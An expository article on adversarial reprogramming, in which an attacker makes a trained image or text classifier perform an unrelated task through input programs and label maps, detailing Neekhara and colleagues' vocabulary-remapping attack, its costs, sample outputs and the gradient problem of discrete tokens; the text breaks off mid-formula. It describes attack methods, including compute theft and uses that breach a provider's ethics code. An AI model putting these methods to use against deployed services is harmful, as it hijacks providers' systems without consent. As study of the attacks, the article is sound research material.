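# Adversarial reprogramming of text classifiers and gradient optimisation of discrete tokens

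## Background: text classifiers, adversarial examples and reprogramming

Adversarial reprogramming is an attack that makes a trained neural network perform a task chosen by the attacker, without changing the network's weights. The attacker supplies a function that converts each input of the new task into one the network accepts, and a rule that maps the network's outputs to answers for the new task. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) introduced the attack for image classifiers in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) extended it to text classifiers in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*.

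Extending these methods from images to text is difficult because text is discrete. An image is a grid of numbers that can each be changed slightly, but a sentence is a sequence of words chosen from a vocabulary, and one word can't be changed gradually into another.

### From a sentence to a label

A text classifier takes text and returns one label from a fixed set. One of the classifiers that Neekhara and colleagues trained sorts questions into six classes by the kind of answer they call for: abbreviation, entity, description, human, location or numeric. For example, the question "Where is the Louvre?" belongs to the location class.

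The software first splits the text into tokens and looks up each token's position in a fixed vocabulary, which has 1,205 entries for this dataset. The tokens here are whole words, but other classifiers use single characters or pieces of words. Suppose the four words are at positions 12, 4, 2 and 871. The classifier then works only with those numbers.

Each number then becomes a one-hot vector, a list of 1,205 zeros with a single 1 at the token's position. Multiplying that vector by the embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry, gives the token's embedding, typically a few dozen or a few hundred real numbers that the model learned during training. Most software skips the multiplication and fetches row 871 directly. But the multiplication also works with vectors that are not one-hot, and the methods for optimising text with gradients depend heavily on that.

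The embeddings go into the network proper. Its basic unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. Layers of such units feed further layers. For text, common designs are the LSTM, which goes through the tokens in order and carries a running state along, and the convolutional network, which slides small filters over neighbouring tokens. The last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

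$$\text{softmax}(z_i)=\frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives an example of this with six scores, the same as the number of classes here. Logits of (0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2, −1.1) become probabilities of roughly (0.055, 0.090, 0.0067, 0.10, 0.74, 0.010). If the classes are in the order given above, "location" has the highest probability, 0.74, so the classifier returns that label.

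### Training, and who can see the gradients

Training fits the weights to examples whose labels are known. Each example gets a loss, a single number for how wrong the classifier was. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the softmax assigned to the right label. With the numbers above, the loss is −ln 0.74, or about 0.3. If the right label had been "human", which had a probability of 0.10, the loss would have been about 2.3.

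Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. It computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, moves each weight slightly against its derivative, and repeats this on the next batch of examples. Backpropagation makes this practical by computing all the derivatives in one pass, working backwards from the loss through the layers and multiplying derivatives according to the chain rule.

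The backward pass uses the chain rule to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, and it can do the same for the input. Someone can therefore hold the weights fixed and use the gradient to change the input instead, provided that the input consists of numbers that can change by small amounts.

All this requires access to the network's internals. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the responses to queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Work on reprogramming uses the terms a bit more loosely, with white-box meaning access to the weights and gradients and black-box meaning access only to the outputs. The black-box attacker in Neekhara and colleagues' work receives labels without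 probabilities, about the least a classifier can return, but knows the vocabulary, which arguably makes the attack gray-box by NIST's definitions.

### A wrong answer or a new task

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier mislabel it. In the standard case, the attacker changes a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier assigns it to a class the attacker chose. NIST traces such attacks on linear spam filters to 2004, and dates the use of gradient optimisation against neural networks to 2013, when two groups discovered it independently. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. In both cases the classifier is still performing its original task, though badly, and a targeted attacker has to choose the label for each input in advance.

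A reprogrammer wants correct answers, to a different task, for every input of that task, including inputs whose answer the reprogrammer does not know. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* gives the compact definition. The 2022 paper starts from a network that performs a task $F: X \to Y$ and an attacker who wants a task $G: \tilde X \to \tilde Y$. The attacker looks for two mappings, $h_{in}: \tilde X \to X$ and $h_{out}: Y \to \tilde Y$, such that

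$$G \approx h_{out}\circ F\circ h_{in}.$$

The network is the victim classifier, $F$ is its original task, and $G$ is the new task. The mapping $h_{in}$ is the adversarial program, and $h_{out}$ is the label map. The definition does not limit how much computation $h_{in}$ may do, so a program that could solve the new task by itself would satisfy it trivially. The interesting cases are those where the program needs little computation and the victim does most of the computing.

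An adversarial example usually has to stay close to a natural input, but reprogrammers submit their own data to the victim model, so they can distort it as much as they like unless they fear that the provider is watching for odd inputs.

Earlier researchers had found single perturbations that work on many inputs, such as a printed patch that makes many image classifiers label an image as a toaster. Elsayed and colleagues present their program as a continuation of that work, but it makes the network compute a whole function instead of giving one forced answer. They also distinguish it from transfer learning, the usual way of reusing a network, in which an engineer retrains some of the parameters on the new task. An outsider who can only send inputs to the network cannot do this.

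### A frame around a digit

Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed six networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 labels. The new tasks were counting squares in a picture, recognising the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and sorting the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes.

Start with a small image, say a digit of 28 by 28 pixels. Place it in the middle of an otherwise blank picture of the size that the victim expects, and call the result $\tilde X$. Then add the program:

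$$X_{adv}=\tilde X+\tanh(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ holds one trainable number for each pixel and colour channel, and tanh squeezes these numbers into the range from −1 to 1, which matches the rescaled pixels of ImageNet pictures. A mask sets the program to zero where the small image sits, so the result looks like a digit inside a frame of coloured noise. The mask is there to make the pictures clearer, and the method works without it. The frame is the same for every digit. In the counting task, where the pictures are 299 by 299 pixels with a 36 by 36 window in the middle, the frame has about 264,000 trainable numbers.

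The label map is fixed by hand before training. The first ten ImageNet labels stand for the ten classes of the new task, although the labels and classes are unrelated. In the counting task, for example, "white shark" means three squares and "ostrich" means ten. *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2021) maps labels to digits in the same way, with the fish "tench" for 0 and "goldfish" for 1.

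What remains is to train $\theta$ by gradient descent on

$$-\log P\big(h(y)\mid X_{adv}\big)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $h(y)$ is the ImageNet label that stands for the correct answer $y$. The first term is the cross-entropy loss from above, measured against the borrowed label. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the program's numbers small and so reduces overfitting. The gradient travels back through the whole victim, whose weights stay frozen, and changes only the frame. Once training is over, the attacker's own work per image is one addition and one look at the label map.

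Reprogramming with a constant frame around the image works only because a deep network combines frame and digit nonlinearly, so the frame changes what the later layers do with the digit. In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the digit's pixels plus a weighted sum of the frame's pixels, so the frame adds the same constant to the output for every image. That constant can push the model towards one class, but it cannot change how the model weighs the digit's pixels.

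Elsayed and colleagues report the following accuracies, in per cent. They tested counting on 100,000 sampled images and the other tasks on test images not used to train the program.

| Victim | Counting squares | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MNIST, pixels shuffled | MNIST, untrained victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93 | 97.53 | 69.11 | 97.09 | 45.39 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.46 | 66.83 | 97.15 | 18.61 |
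| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94 | 97.44 | 67.19 | 96.83 | 11.35 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63 | 95.34 | 62.10 | 96.91 | 10.32 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43 | 96.64 | 63.01 | 96.78 | 17.56 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66 | 94.96 | 58.58 | 97.17 | 93.25 |

Guessing would give about 10 per cent accuracy on any of these tasks. On MNIST, training and test accuracy differ by well under a point for every victim, so the program has not just memorised its examples. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is much lower, but it is probably a better guide to what a frame can do, since MNIST is an easy dataset. The paper compares the CIFAR-10 results with those of plain fully connected networks, but does not establish whether they are limited by what a frame can express or by the difficulty of training it.

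Elsayed and colleagues tested whether ImageNet networks can classify digits because digits look a bit like things in photographs. They scrambled the pixels of every digit, so that nothing resembled a natural image, and trained new programs. Accuracy, shown in the column with shuffled pixels, barely changed, and it rose for four of the six victim networks. The programs therefore don't depend much on visual likeness between the two tasks, which made it plausible that the attack would also work between quite unrelated kinds of data.

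Reprogramming seems to work better when the victim network has been trained. With random weights, five of the six networks scored far below their trained versions, three of them below 18 per cent. The sixth, ResNet V2 50, still reached 93.25 per cent, so at least one untrained network could be reprogrammed. The paper suggests that the low scores may simply be due to poor scaling of the random weights.

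Adversarial training, a common defence in which the network's owner adds adversarial examples to the training data, gave almost no protection against reprogramming. An adversarially trained Inception V3 still classified digits with 97.52 per cent accuracy after reprogramming, compared with 97.53 per cent for the ordinary version. Such training prepares a network for small perturbations, and a frame is a far larger change. The attack also worked, though less accurately, when the frame was very small or nearly invisible, and when the digit and program were both hidden inside an ordinary photograph.

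### Stolen computing and forbidden uses

Elsayed and colleagues describe two possible harms. The more direct one is theft of computing resources. For example, an attacker could reprogram an image classifier that a photo-hosting company pays to run, use it to solve image CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and then open spam accounts in bulk. The other harm, which they call a major danger, is that an attacker may use the system for a task that violates its provider's code of ethics. Neekhara and colleagues repeat both concerns for text classifiers.

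These harms were hypothetical. The experiments used publicly available weights with full access to gradients, and no real photo service was made to solve CAPTCHAs. An attacker who has the weights can also run the model themselves, which gives them less reason to steal computing time from a service. The theft makes most sense when the service runs a model with public weights, so that the attacker can train the adversarial program offline, or when the attacker can train it using only the service's outputs. Whether the savings would justify the effort depends on how good a classifier the attacker could have trained cheaply without a victim.

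Reprogramming has since been used for non-adversarial purposes too. Zheng and colleagues cite results in which it beat fine-tuning when training data was scarce, and suggest that this is because a program has far fewer parameters to fit than a network. In *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025) group reprogramming with prompt tuning and with giving a language model examples in its prompt, since all three repurpose a model without changing its parameters.

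### Adding θ to a list of word numbers

For images, $\tilde X+\tanh(\theta)$ is still an image. Moving a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 makes it slightly brighter, and the gradient predicts the small change in the loss. NIST notes more generally that attackers can apply gradient methods directly to images because the image domain is continuous, whereas text is discrete.

The question about the Louvre reached the classifier as 12, 4, 2, 871. Adding 0.3 to the last number gives 871.3, but the embedding matrix has no row 871.3. Rounding does not help, because a small enough change rounds back to 871, while a larger one rounds to 872, which is whatever word comes next in the list. The numbering is arbitrary, so word 872 is no closer in meaning to "Louvre" than word 15 is. Small increases and decreases along this scale therefore have no meaning, and neither does a derivative.

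Adding $\theta$ to the one-hot vectors or the embeddings instead would allow the use of real numbers and gradients, but the sum would almost never be the vector of an actual token, so an attacker who can only send text could not submit it. Surrounding the sentence with extra words has the same problem, because those words must also be actual tokens. Neekhara and colleagues note that the additive program works only for networks with a continuous input space. They replace it with a program that swaps tokens for other tokens, and its output must be a sequence of tokens from the victim's vocabulary, $V_S$.

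## How vocabulary remapping repurposes a text classifier

Neekhara and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2019, build their attack on text from the same three parts as the attack on images. The adversarial program $f_\theta$ converts a sequence $t$ of the new task, whose tokens come from the list $V_T$, into a sequence $s$ of tokens from $V_S$. The victim $C$ labels $s$, and the label map $f_L$ translates that label. The attacker's answer for $t$ is then

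$$f_L\big(C(f_\theta(t))\big).$$

An attacker with access to the victim's gradients can train the program's parameters $\theta$ using the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation, which replaces each chosen token with a mixture of tokens. If the victim returns only labels, the attacker can instead use REINFORCE, which learns from whether each label is correct.

In one experiment, the victim is the six-class question classifier, and the new task is to classify surnames as Dutch, Scottish, Polish, Korean or Portuguese. The program converts the nine letters of "Henriques" into a string of English words that includes "Who" twice. The classifier labels this string "human", which the label map converts to "Portuguese", the correct answer.

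The new task's tokens here are letters, while the victim's are words. The program can still map one to the other because it works only with positions in the two vocabulary lists. Neekhara and colleagues also did the reverse, mapping the words of a question to characters for a classifier trained on surnames.

### The label map and the number of classes

As in the image attack, the attacker fixes a one-to-one label map before training. In the surname experiment, "entity" stands for Korean, "abbreviation" for Dutch, "description" for Polish, "location" for Scottish and "human" for Portuguese, while "numeric" is unassigned. The pairs are arbitrary, like the sharks and ostriches that stood for numbers of squares. In *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2023) call such a map "ruleless" and ask why reprogramming of image classifiers still works with one. Part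 of the answer is that the attacker trains the program after choosing the map, so the program can adapt to it.

Each class of the new task needs its own label from the victim classifier, so the new task can have no more classes than the original one. Neekhara and colleagues used five datasets: surnames from 18 languages, a subset of those surnames from five languages, questions in six classes, and Arabic tweets and IMDB film reviews, both labelled positive or negative. A classifier for 18 languages can therefore be repurposed for the questions or the tweets. A classifier for film reviews has only two labels, so the tweets are the only one of these tasks it can be repurposed for.

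Dropping the one-to-one rule would not lift this limit, because six possible labels can never lead to more than six different answers. Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, analyse this situation for any classifier that returns only a label. Given a set of inputs, the program determines which patterns of victim labels are reachable, and the label map can only rename the labels within a pattern. They prove that the number of answer patterns the attacker can produce is at most

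$$(\text{reachable label patterns})\times(\text{most renamings of any one pattern}).$$

A label map fixed in advance allows exactly one renaming, so the second factor is 1, and everything the attacker's construction learns must come from the program. If the program sends a Dutch surname and a Polish surname to the same victim label, no label map can separate them. An advantage of the fixed map is that it adds nothing to Ye, Chen and Liu's bound on the error from having too few training examples, because the bound uses the logarithms of the two factors and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

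Researchers who reprogram image classifiers have since tried looser label maps. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) describes two methods. Bayesian-guided Label Mapping estimates a probability for every pair of an original label and a new one, and the other method lets several original labels stand for one new class. *You Only Reprogram Once* (2026) fits weighted sums of all the victim's scores, plus constants. An attacker who receives scores is no longer strictly bound by the number of labels, since a list of real numbers can take far more than six values. The text experiments used none of these methods, and their black-box version could not have used the last one because the victim returned no scores.

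### Three possible programs

The simplest program would be a substitution table that replaces each token of $V_T$ with a token of $V_S$, regardless of the surrounding tokens. The letter "s" would become the same word at the start of "Scott" as at the end of "Henriques". Such a table takes little compute to train and run, but Neekhara and colleagues expected it to be too weak, and their experiments confirmed this.

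The other extreme is a machine translation model, a neural network that processes the whole input sequence and then produces an output sequence of any length. Neekhara and colleagues consider this a good choice in theory but reject it because training and running it would take at least about as much computation as training and running a new classifier for the new task. An attacker with that much computation available has little reason to repurpose a victim's classifier.

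They chose a program between these two, called context-based vocabulary remapping. It still outputs one token for each position, but that token depends on both the input token at that position and its neighbours.

### Adding up scores from neighbouring tokens

The program is a three-dimensional array $\theta$ of size $k\times|V_T|\times|V_S|$, where $|V_T|$ and $|V_S|$ are the numbers of tokens in the new task's vocabulary and the victim's vocabulary. The context size $k$ is the number of input tokens that influence each output token. The array consists of $k$ tables, one for each position in a window that slides along the input. Each table has a row for each of the new task's tokens and a column for each of the victim's. A high score in an entry makes the column's token a more likely output when the row's token is at that position in the window.

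To choose the output at position $i$, the program takes one row from each table and adds the rows:

$$h_i=\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\theta\big[j,\;t_{\,i+\lfloor k/2\rfloor-j}\big],\qquad \pi_i=\text{softmax}(h_i).$$

Here $\lfloor k/2\rfloor$ is $k/2$ rounded down. With $k=5$, the sum runs from the token two places right of position $i$ to the token two places left. The result $h_i$ is a list of $|V_S|$ scores, which the softmax turns into the probabilities $\pi_i$. The program then draws the output token $s_i$ at random from $\pi_i$, independently of its draws at the other positions.

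A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the new task uses three symbols, a, b and c, the victim's vocabulary consists of four words, and $k=3$. The array then has 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 numbers, for example these:

| Place in the window | Symbol | who | where | what | when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left neighbour | a | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left neighbour | b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Left neighbour | c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
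| The position itself | a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The position itself | b | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The position itself | c | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Right neighbour | a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right neighbour | b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right neighbour | c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In "abc", the scores for b are the sum of (3, 0, 0, 0) from its left neighbour a, (0, 2, 0, 0) from b itself and (1, 0, 0, 0) from its right neighbour c. The softmax turns this sum, (4, 2, 0, 0), into probabilities of about 0.85, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.02, so b most likely becomes "who". In "cba", b gets the scores (0, 3, 0, 1), and "where" has a probability of 0.81. With $k=1$, only the three middle rows would exist, and b would become "where" with a probability of 0.71 in both strings.

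If the missing neighbours at the two ends contribute zeros, the a in "abc" most likely becomes "when" and the c most likely becomes "what", each with a probability of 0.87. The most likely output is therefore "when who what", with a probability of 0.87 × 0.85 × 0.87, or about 0.65, so the program would output something else about one time in three. An attacker who wants the same output every time can take the highest-scoring word at each position instead of drawing at random.

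Neekhara and colleagues implement this program as a single layer of one-dimensional convolution. At each position, every filter computes a weighted sum of the numbers in its window. The layer has one filter for each token in $V_S$, and its input at each place is the one-hot vector of a token from $V_T$. Nearly all the products in the weighted sum are therefore zero, leaving the sum of $k$ entries from the array. Together, the filters compute the sum of $k$ rows in the formula.

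Because the contributions are added together, a combination of neighbours has no effect beyond the neighbours' separate effects. For example, no choice of the 36 numbers gives "who" a higher score than "where" for the b in "aba" and "cbc" but a lower one for the b in "abc" and "cba". Both pairs of strings use the same rows, since a and c each appear once on the left and once on the right. The total advantage of "who" over "where" is therefore the same for both pairs, so it cannot be positive for one and negative for the other. The softmax does not change this, because it keeps the scores in the same order. Distinctions of this kind have to come from the later layers, which belong to the victim classifier.

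### Padding

The program always gives the victim exactly $N$ tokens, the most it accepts. The program puts $\lfloor k/2\rfloor$ copies of a dummy token before the input and fills the remaining space after it with more copies. If the input has more than $N$ tokens, the program uses only the first $N$.

Dummy tokens fill the rest of the window after a short input ends. Their scores are the same at every position and for every input, and training can adjust them. Arabic tweets in this dataset average 9.7 words, compared with 246.8 for film reviews, so a classifier built for reviews may receive a short stretch that depends on the tweet followed by a long one that does not. The long stretch somewhat resembles the constant frame around the digit in the image attack, but it is less flexible because the padded positions all share one set of probabilities, while the frame has a separate number for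 every pixel and colour channel.

### Size and running cost

All of the main experiments used $k=5$. The vocabulary sizes that Neekhara and colleagues report then give the following sizes for $\theta$:

| Victim's original task | New task | Tokens in $V_S$ | Tokens in $V_T$ | Numbers in $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Surnames, 5 languages | 1,205 | 66 | 397,650 |
| Questions | Arabic tweets | 1,205 | 955 | 5,753,875 |
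| Surnames, 18 languages | Questions | 90 | 1,205 | 542,250 |
| Surnames, 18 languages | Arabic tweets | 90 | 955 | 429,750 |
| Film reviews | Arabic tweets | 10,000 | 955 | 47,750,000 |

The last program is very large for a task with 1,600 training tweets. In the black-box attack, Neekhara and colleagues limited the outputs to the 1,000 most frequent words of the film-review vocabulary because REINFORCE has to find good words by trial and error, and 10,000 options at each position are too many. This limit reduces the array to 4.775 million numbers.

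These programs can be larger than the classifier they save the attacker from training. An LSTM of the size used in the paper, with embeddings and a running state of 256 numbers each, needs roughly 770,000 weights to classify the tweets directly. The program that remaps the tweets for the film-review classifier has about 62 times as many. The program that remaps surnames for the question classifier is smaller than a new LSTM, with 397,650 numbers against about 540,000.

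Running the program takes much less computation than its size suggests. *Blind Spots of Neural Sequence Models* (Neekhara, 2019), a master's thesis that reprints an earlier version of the paper, gives a running time proportional to $k\times|V_S|\times\text{length}(t)$. The size of $V_T$ does not affect the running time, because the program fetches only the rows it needs. For each output word in the surname experiment, it adds five rows of 1,205 scores, or about 6,000 additions. An LSTM with the dimensions above does more than 500,000 multiplications for each token. With an output vocabulary of 10,000 words, the program would need about 50,000 additions per position, plus the softmax. So the attacker saves computation on each input, but in some of the experiments saves no memory.

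Neekhara and colleagues also remark that an attacker could implement the program as a look-up table that lists an output token for every combination of $k$ input tokens. In principle, the running time would then depend only on the length of the input, but the table would be enormous. With 66 symbols and $k = 5$, it would need $66^5$ entries, or about 1.25 billion. At two bytes per entry, the table would take 2.5 gigabytes, while the array needs about 1.6 megabytes at four bytes per number. With the 955 words of the Arabic tweets, the number of combinations rises to about 790 trillion, which rules out a full table. In practice, one adds $k$ rows of the array instead.

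More realistically, an attacker could keep a partial table, storing results for combinations that have already come up and computing the rest when needed. The 3,632 training surnames average about 6.5 letters, so they contain at most about 31,000 different combinations, even counting windows that extend past the end of a name. A stored table must hold one fixed word for each combination, so it works only if the attacker has replaced the random draws with the highest-scoring word.

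### How much context the program needs

Neekhara and colleagues tested the effect of context by training programs with $k$ equal to 1, 3, 5 and 7. They repurposed the question classifier for surnames and the 18-language classifier for Arabic tweets. For each pair of tasks, the victims were an LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM (which processes the text in both directions) and a convolutional network.

Accuracy was clearly lowest with $k=1$, which is plain substitution, and improved with larger values of $k$. But each extra place in the window adds a table of $|V_T|\times|V_S|$ numbers, which is 79,530 for surnames and the question classifier. Neekhara and colleagues chose $k=5$ as a reasonable compromise for these tasks, without claiming it is the best value in general.

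Unless training failed to find a good substitution table, $k=1$ does poorly because it ignores each token's neighbours. Its array is large enough to hold a good table, since every token of the new task has its own row of freely adjustable scores, which can represent any choice of output word or any random mixture of words.

The neighbours probably help in part because they let the input carry more information about each word. In the Arabic experiment, a substitution table that maps each of the 955 words to one of 90 characters must assign more than ten words to a character on average, so the victim receives identical input for different words. This loss may matter less for sentiment than for other tasks, since a table could still use different characters for positive and negative words. With $k=5$, each Arabic word influences up to five consecutive characters, which together can carry more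 information about the word than one character can.

A shortage of tokens can't explain the advantage in the surname experiment, where each of the 66 symbols could have its own word with more than 1,100 words left over. The advantage more likely comes from groups of letters. The ending "-ski" is much stronger evidence of a name's origin than the same three letters taken separately, and a window of three or more letters can add the scores of all three at one position. The victim could in principle detect such groups by itself in a substituted string, but it was trained on questions, where the corresponding groups of words may never have occurred.

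### Surnames rewritten as questions

Neekhara and colleagues print ten surnames with the strings that the program produced for a convolutional question classifier. Four of them are:

| Surname | True origin | Victim's label | Read as | Program's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henriques | Portuguese | human | Portuguese | other always live What Who does ind Who gold is off |
| Ryoo | Korean | entity | Korean | white sport substance animal All off |
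| Murphy | Scottish | location | Scottish | world live exp city What university All is off |
| Maly | Polish | location | Scottish | world attend home abb home is off |

The outputs make no sense as English, but the method doesn't require them to. Neekhara and colleagues point out that many of the words still fit the label. "Who" appears in strings that the classifier labels "human", and "world" and "city" appear in strings that it labels "location". They conclude that the program uses associations that the classifier learned during its original training. The Polish name "Maly" was misclassified as Scottish because the program turned it into "world" and "home", the classifier returned "location", and the label map converted that into "Scottish".

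The printed strings run two or three words past the last letter of the surname, and all ten end in "off". A five-position window still contains a letter at the first two positions after the name, but only dummy tokens from the third position on. "Off" is therefore probably the program's usual output for padding.

Some of the other words, such as "abb", "exp", "ind" and, in another of the ten strings, "cremat", are codes for subclasses of this dataset, not English words one would expect in a list of questions. Hugging Face's *Text Retrieval Conference Question Answering* lists "abb" and "exp" as subclasses of abbreviation, "cremat" as a subclass of entity, and "def", "desc" and "manner" as subclasses of description. In Hugging Face's sample questions, "ind" is a subclass of human. Ordinary words such as "sport", "substance" and "city" are subclass names too. Nine of the ten strings contain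 the name of a subclass of the label that the classifier returned. The exception is "Maly", which is also the only error among the ten.

The program can only output tokens from the victim's vocabulary, so the subclass codes must have been in that vocabulary. The most likely explanation is that Neekhara and colleagues left the codes in the question text when they prepared the data. The question lengths fit this explanation, since the average is 10 words in TensorFlow's *trec* and Neekhara and colleagues report 11.2, about one token more. Different ways of splitting the text could also account for the difference, so this evidence is not conclusive.

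If the codes did stay in, the question classifier could identify most classes from a single token. Its original task would then have been easier than it appears, and the program could have used a few words that point very strongly to particular labels. The codes would also affect the experiments in which questions are the new task, because the program would receive them as part of its input. Three of the five task pairs use the questions as either the original or the new task. The other two, which send Arabic tweets to classifiers trained on surnames or film reviews, would be unaffected.

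## Why choosing tokens blocks gradient descent

To train the remapping program by gradient descent, an attacker needs to know how the victim's loss changes when each number in $\theta$ changes slightly. The scores $h_i$ are sums of entries of $\theta$, so their derivatives are simple, and the victim's layers have derivatives because its owner trained them by gradient descent. The problem is the step between them, where the program turns a list of scores into a single token.

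### Where the chain of derivatives breaks

In the toy program above, the b in "abc" has a score of 4 for "who", 2 for "where" and 0 for the other two words. A program that always takes the highest-scoring word outputs "who". Suppose the victim would give the right answer if that word were "where". Raising the score of "where" to 2.01, or even 3.9, is a step in the right direction, but the output is still "who", so the victim receives the same text and the loss stays the same. Once the score passes 4, the output switches to "where" and the loss drops all at once.

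The derivative of the loss with respect to this score is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives along the chain from $\theta$ to the loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}\cdot\frac{\partial e_i}{\partial s_i}\cdot\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial h_i}\cdot\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial\theta}$$

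Here $L$ is the loss, $s_i$ is the chosen token written as a one-hot vector, and $e_i$ is its embedding. The third factor, which measures how the choice changes with the scores, is zero. This makes the whole product zero, so gradient descent leaves $\theta$ at its starting value.

*Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023), a monograph on networks that make discrete choices internally, simplifies the problem to a single coin that shows 1 if a score $s$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. As $s$ goes from −5 to 5, the result changes only at $s = 0$. The derivative is zero everywhere else, so it doesn't indicate how far away the change is or in which direction.

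Neekhara and colleagues' program draws its tokens at random instead of taking the highest-scoring one, but this does not restore the derivative. To draw the word for b, software typically generates a random number between 0 and 1 and returns "who" if the number is below the probability of "who", 0.853. A small change in $\theta$ might raise that probability to 0.854, but if the random number was 0.4, the word is still "who". For almost every random number, a small enough change in $\theta$ does not change the drawn word.

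The probabilities do change smoothly. With the boundary at 0.854, about one more draw in a thousand gives "who". An attacker might therefore get a gradient from the average result of many draws, even though no single draw has one.

### Trying every string

Without gradients, the most direct approach is to try everything. A surname of seven letters becomes seven of the question classifier's 1,205 words. That allows

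$$1{,}205^7\approx 3.7\times 10^{21}$$

different strings, even without the padding. At a million strings per second, testing them all would take about 117 million years.

This search would also find the best string for only one surname, leaving the attacker with no rule for the next. To get a program, the attacker has to search over programs, and there are far more programs than strings. Even a plain substitution table for the 66 surname symbols has about $2\times10^{203}$ possible versions.

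Changing one word at a time takes little compute. A string of seven words has only 8,428 neighbours that differ in one position, and a fast classifier can label all of them. But two words may help only in combination, and a search that changes one word at a time never finds such a pair. Methods that swap tokens this way are still among the main alternatives to the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation.

### The expected loss

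Suppose the attacker keeps a list of probabilities $\pi_i$ for each position $i$, draws each token independently, and asks for the average loss over all possible draws. This average is the expected loss:

$$F(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)=\sum_{s}\pi_1(s_1)\cdots\pi_n(s_n)\,L(s),$$

where the sum runs over every string $s$ of $n$ tokens. Each string contributes its own loss, multiplied by the probability of drawing it. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, start from this objective when they write adversarial text.

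The expected loss is smooth in the probabilities, and every number in it comes from a real string. A case with two positions and two words shows how it behaves. Suppose the losses are:

| String | Loss |
|---|---|
| who who | 2 |
| who where | 1 |
| where who | 0.5 |
| where where | 3 |

If both positions are even mixtures of "who" and "where", the expected loss is the average over the four possible strings, 1.625. If the first position stays mixed, choosing "who" for the second gives an expected loss of (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, and choosing "where" gives (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Any mixture of the two words gives something in between, so the expected loss is lowest with all the probability on "who". With "who" fixed in second place, the loss is 2 if the first word is "who" and 0.5 if it is "where". The attacker therefore chooses "where", and the result is an ordinary string, "where who".

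The same steps work for any number of positions and words. With the other positions held fixed, $F$ is a weighted average of one number per word, so it is never below the smallest of those numbers. The attacker can therefore replace each mixture with a single word, one position at a time, without raising the expected loss. So some single string attains the minimum of $F$.

Mathematicians call a function like this a multilinear extension, because it is linear in each variable when the others stay fixed. *Submodular Functions* (2009), a survey, defines it for yes-or-no choices and shows that it equals the original function's expected value when each choice is drawn independently. *Efficient Informed Proposals for Discrete Distributions via Newton's Series Approximation* (2023) extends the definition to choices with more than two options.

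Descent may not find the minimum, even though the minimum is at a string. Suppose the first position starts with a probability of 0.9 for "who". The second position then has an expected loss of 1.85 with "who" and 1.2 with "where", so it moves to "where", and the first position then settles on "who". The resulting string, "who where", has a loss of 1. A better string exists, but the search is stuck because changing only the first word raises the loss to 3 and changing only the second raises it to 2.

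The guarantee also weakens when the attacker trains a program instead of a single text, because the program has to reuse its probabilities. For example, suppose a plain substitution table receives the new input "aa", and the victim's loss is 0 if it receives two different words and 1 if it receives the same word twice. A fixed table always produces the same word twice, for a loss of 1. A table that turns each "a" into "who" or "where" with equal probability produces two different words half the time, so its expected loss is 0.5, which is better than any deterministic table can achieve. This problem arises less often for a program with a window of neighbours, which shares probabilities only between positions whose windows match.

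The larger obstacle is that computing $F$ exactly means adding one term per string, which for seven positions and 1,205 words is again 3.7 × 10²¹ terms. This requires evaluating every string, after which the best one could be picked directly, without the gradient. The exact sum is practical only for very small problems. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* gives the example of three yes-or-no choices, which need eight evaluations, and notes that results tend to be good when the exact sum is feasible.

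For larger problems, the attacker can estimate the expected loss from a sample of strings. Its gradient is harder to estimate, because $\theta$ affects the loss only by changing the probability of each string, and the sampled strings have no derivative with respect to $\theta$. REINFORCE solves this by using a different formula for the gradient, which can be estimated from samples.

### The loss of an averaged embedding

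There is a much cheaper way to make the problem continuous, which is to average the words before the victim processes them. The embedding matrix accepts any list of weights in place of a one-hot vector. For position $i$, the victim then receives

$$e(\pi_i)=\sum_{j}\pi_i(j)\,e(j),$$

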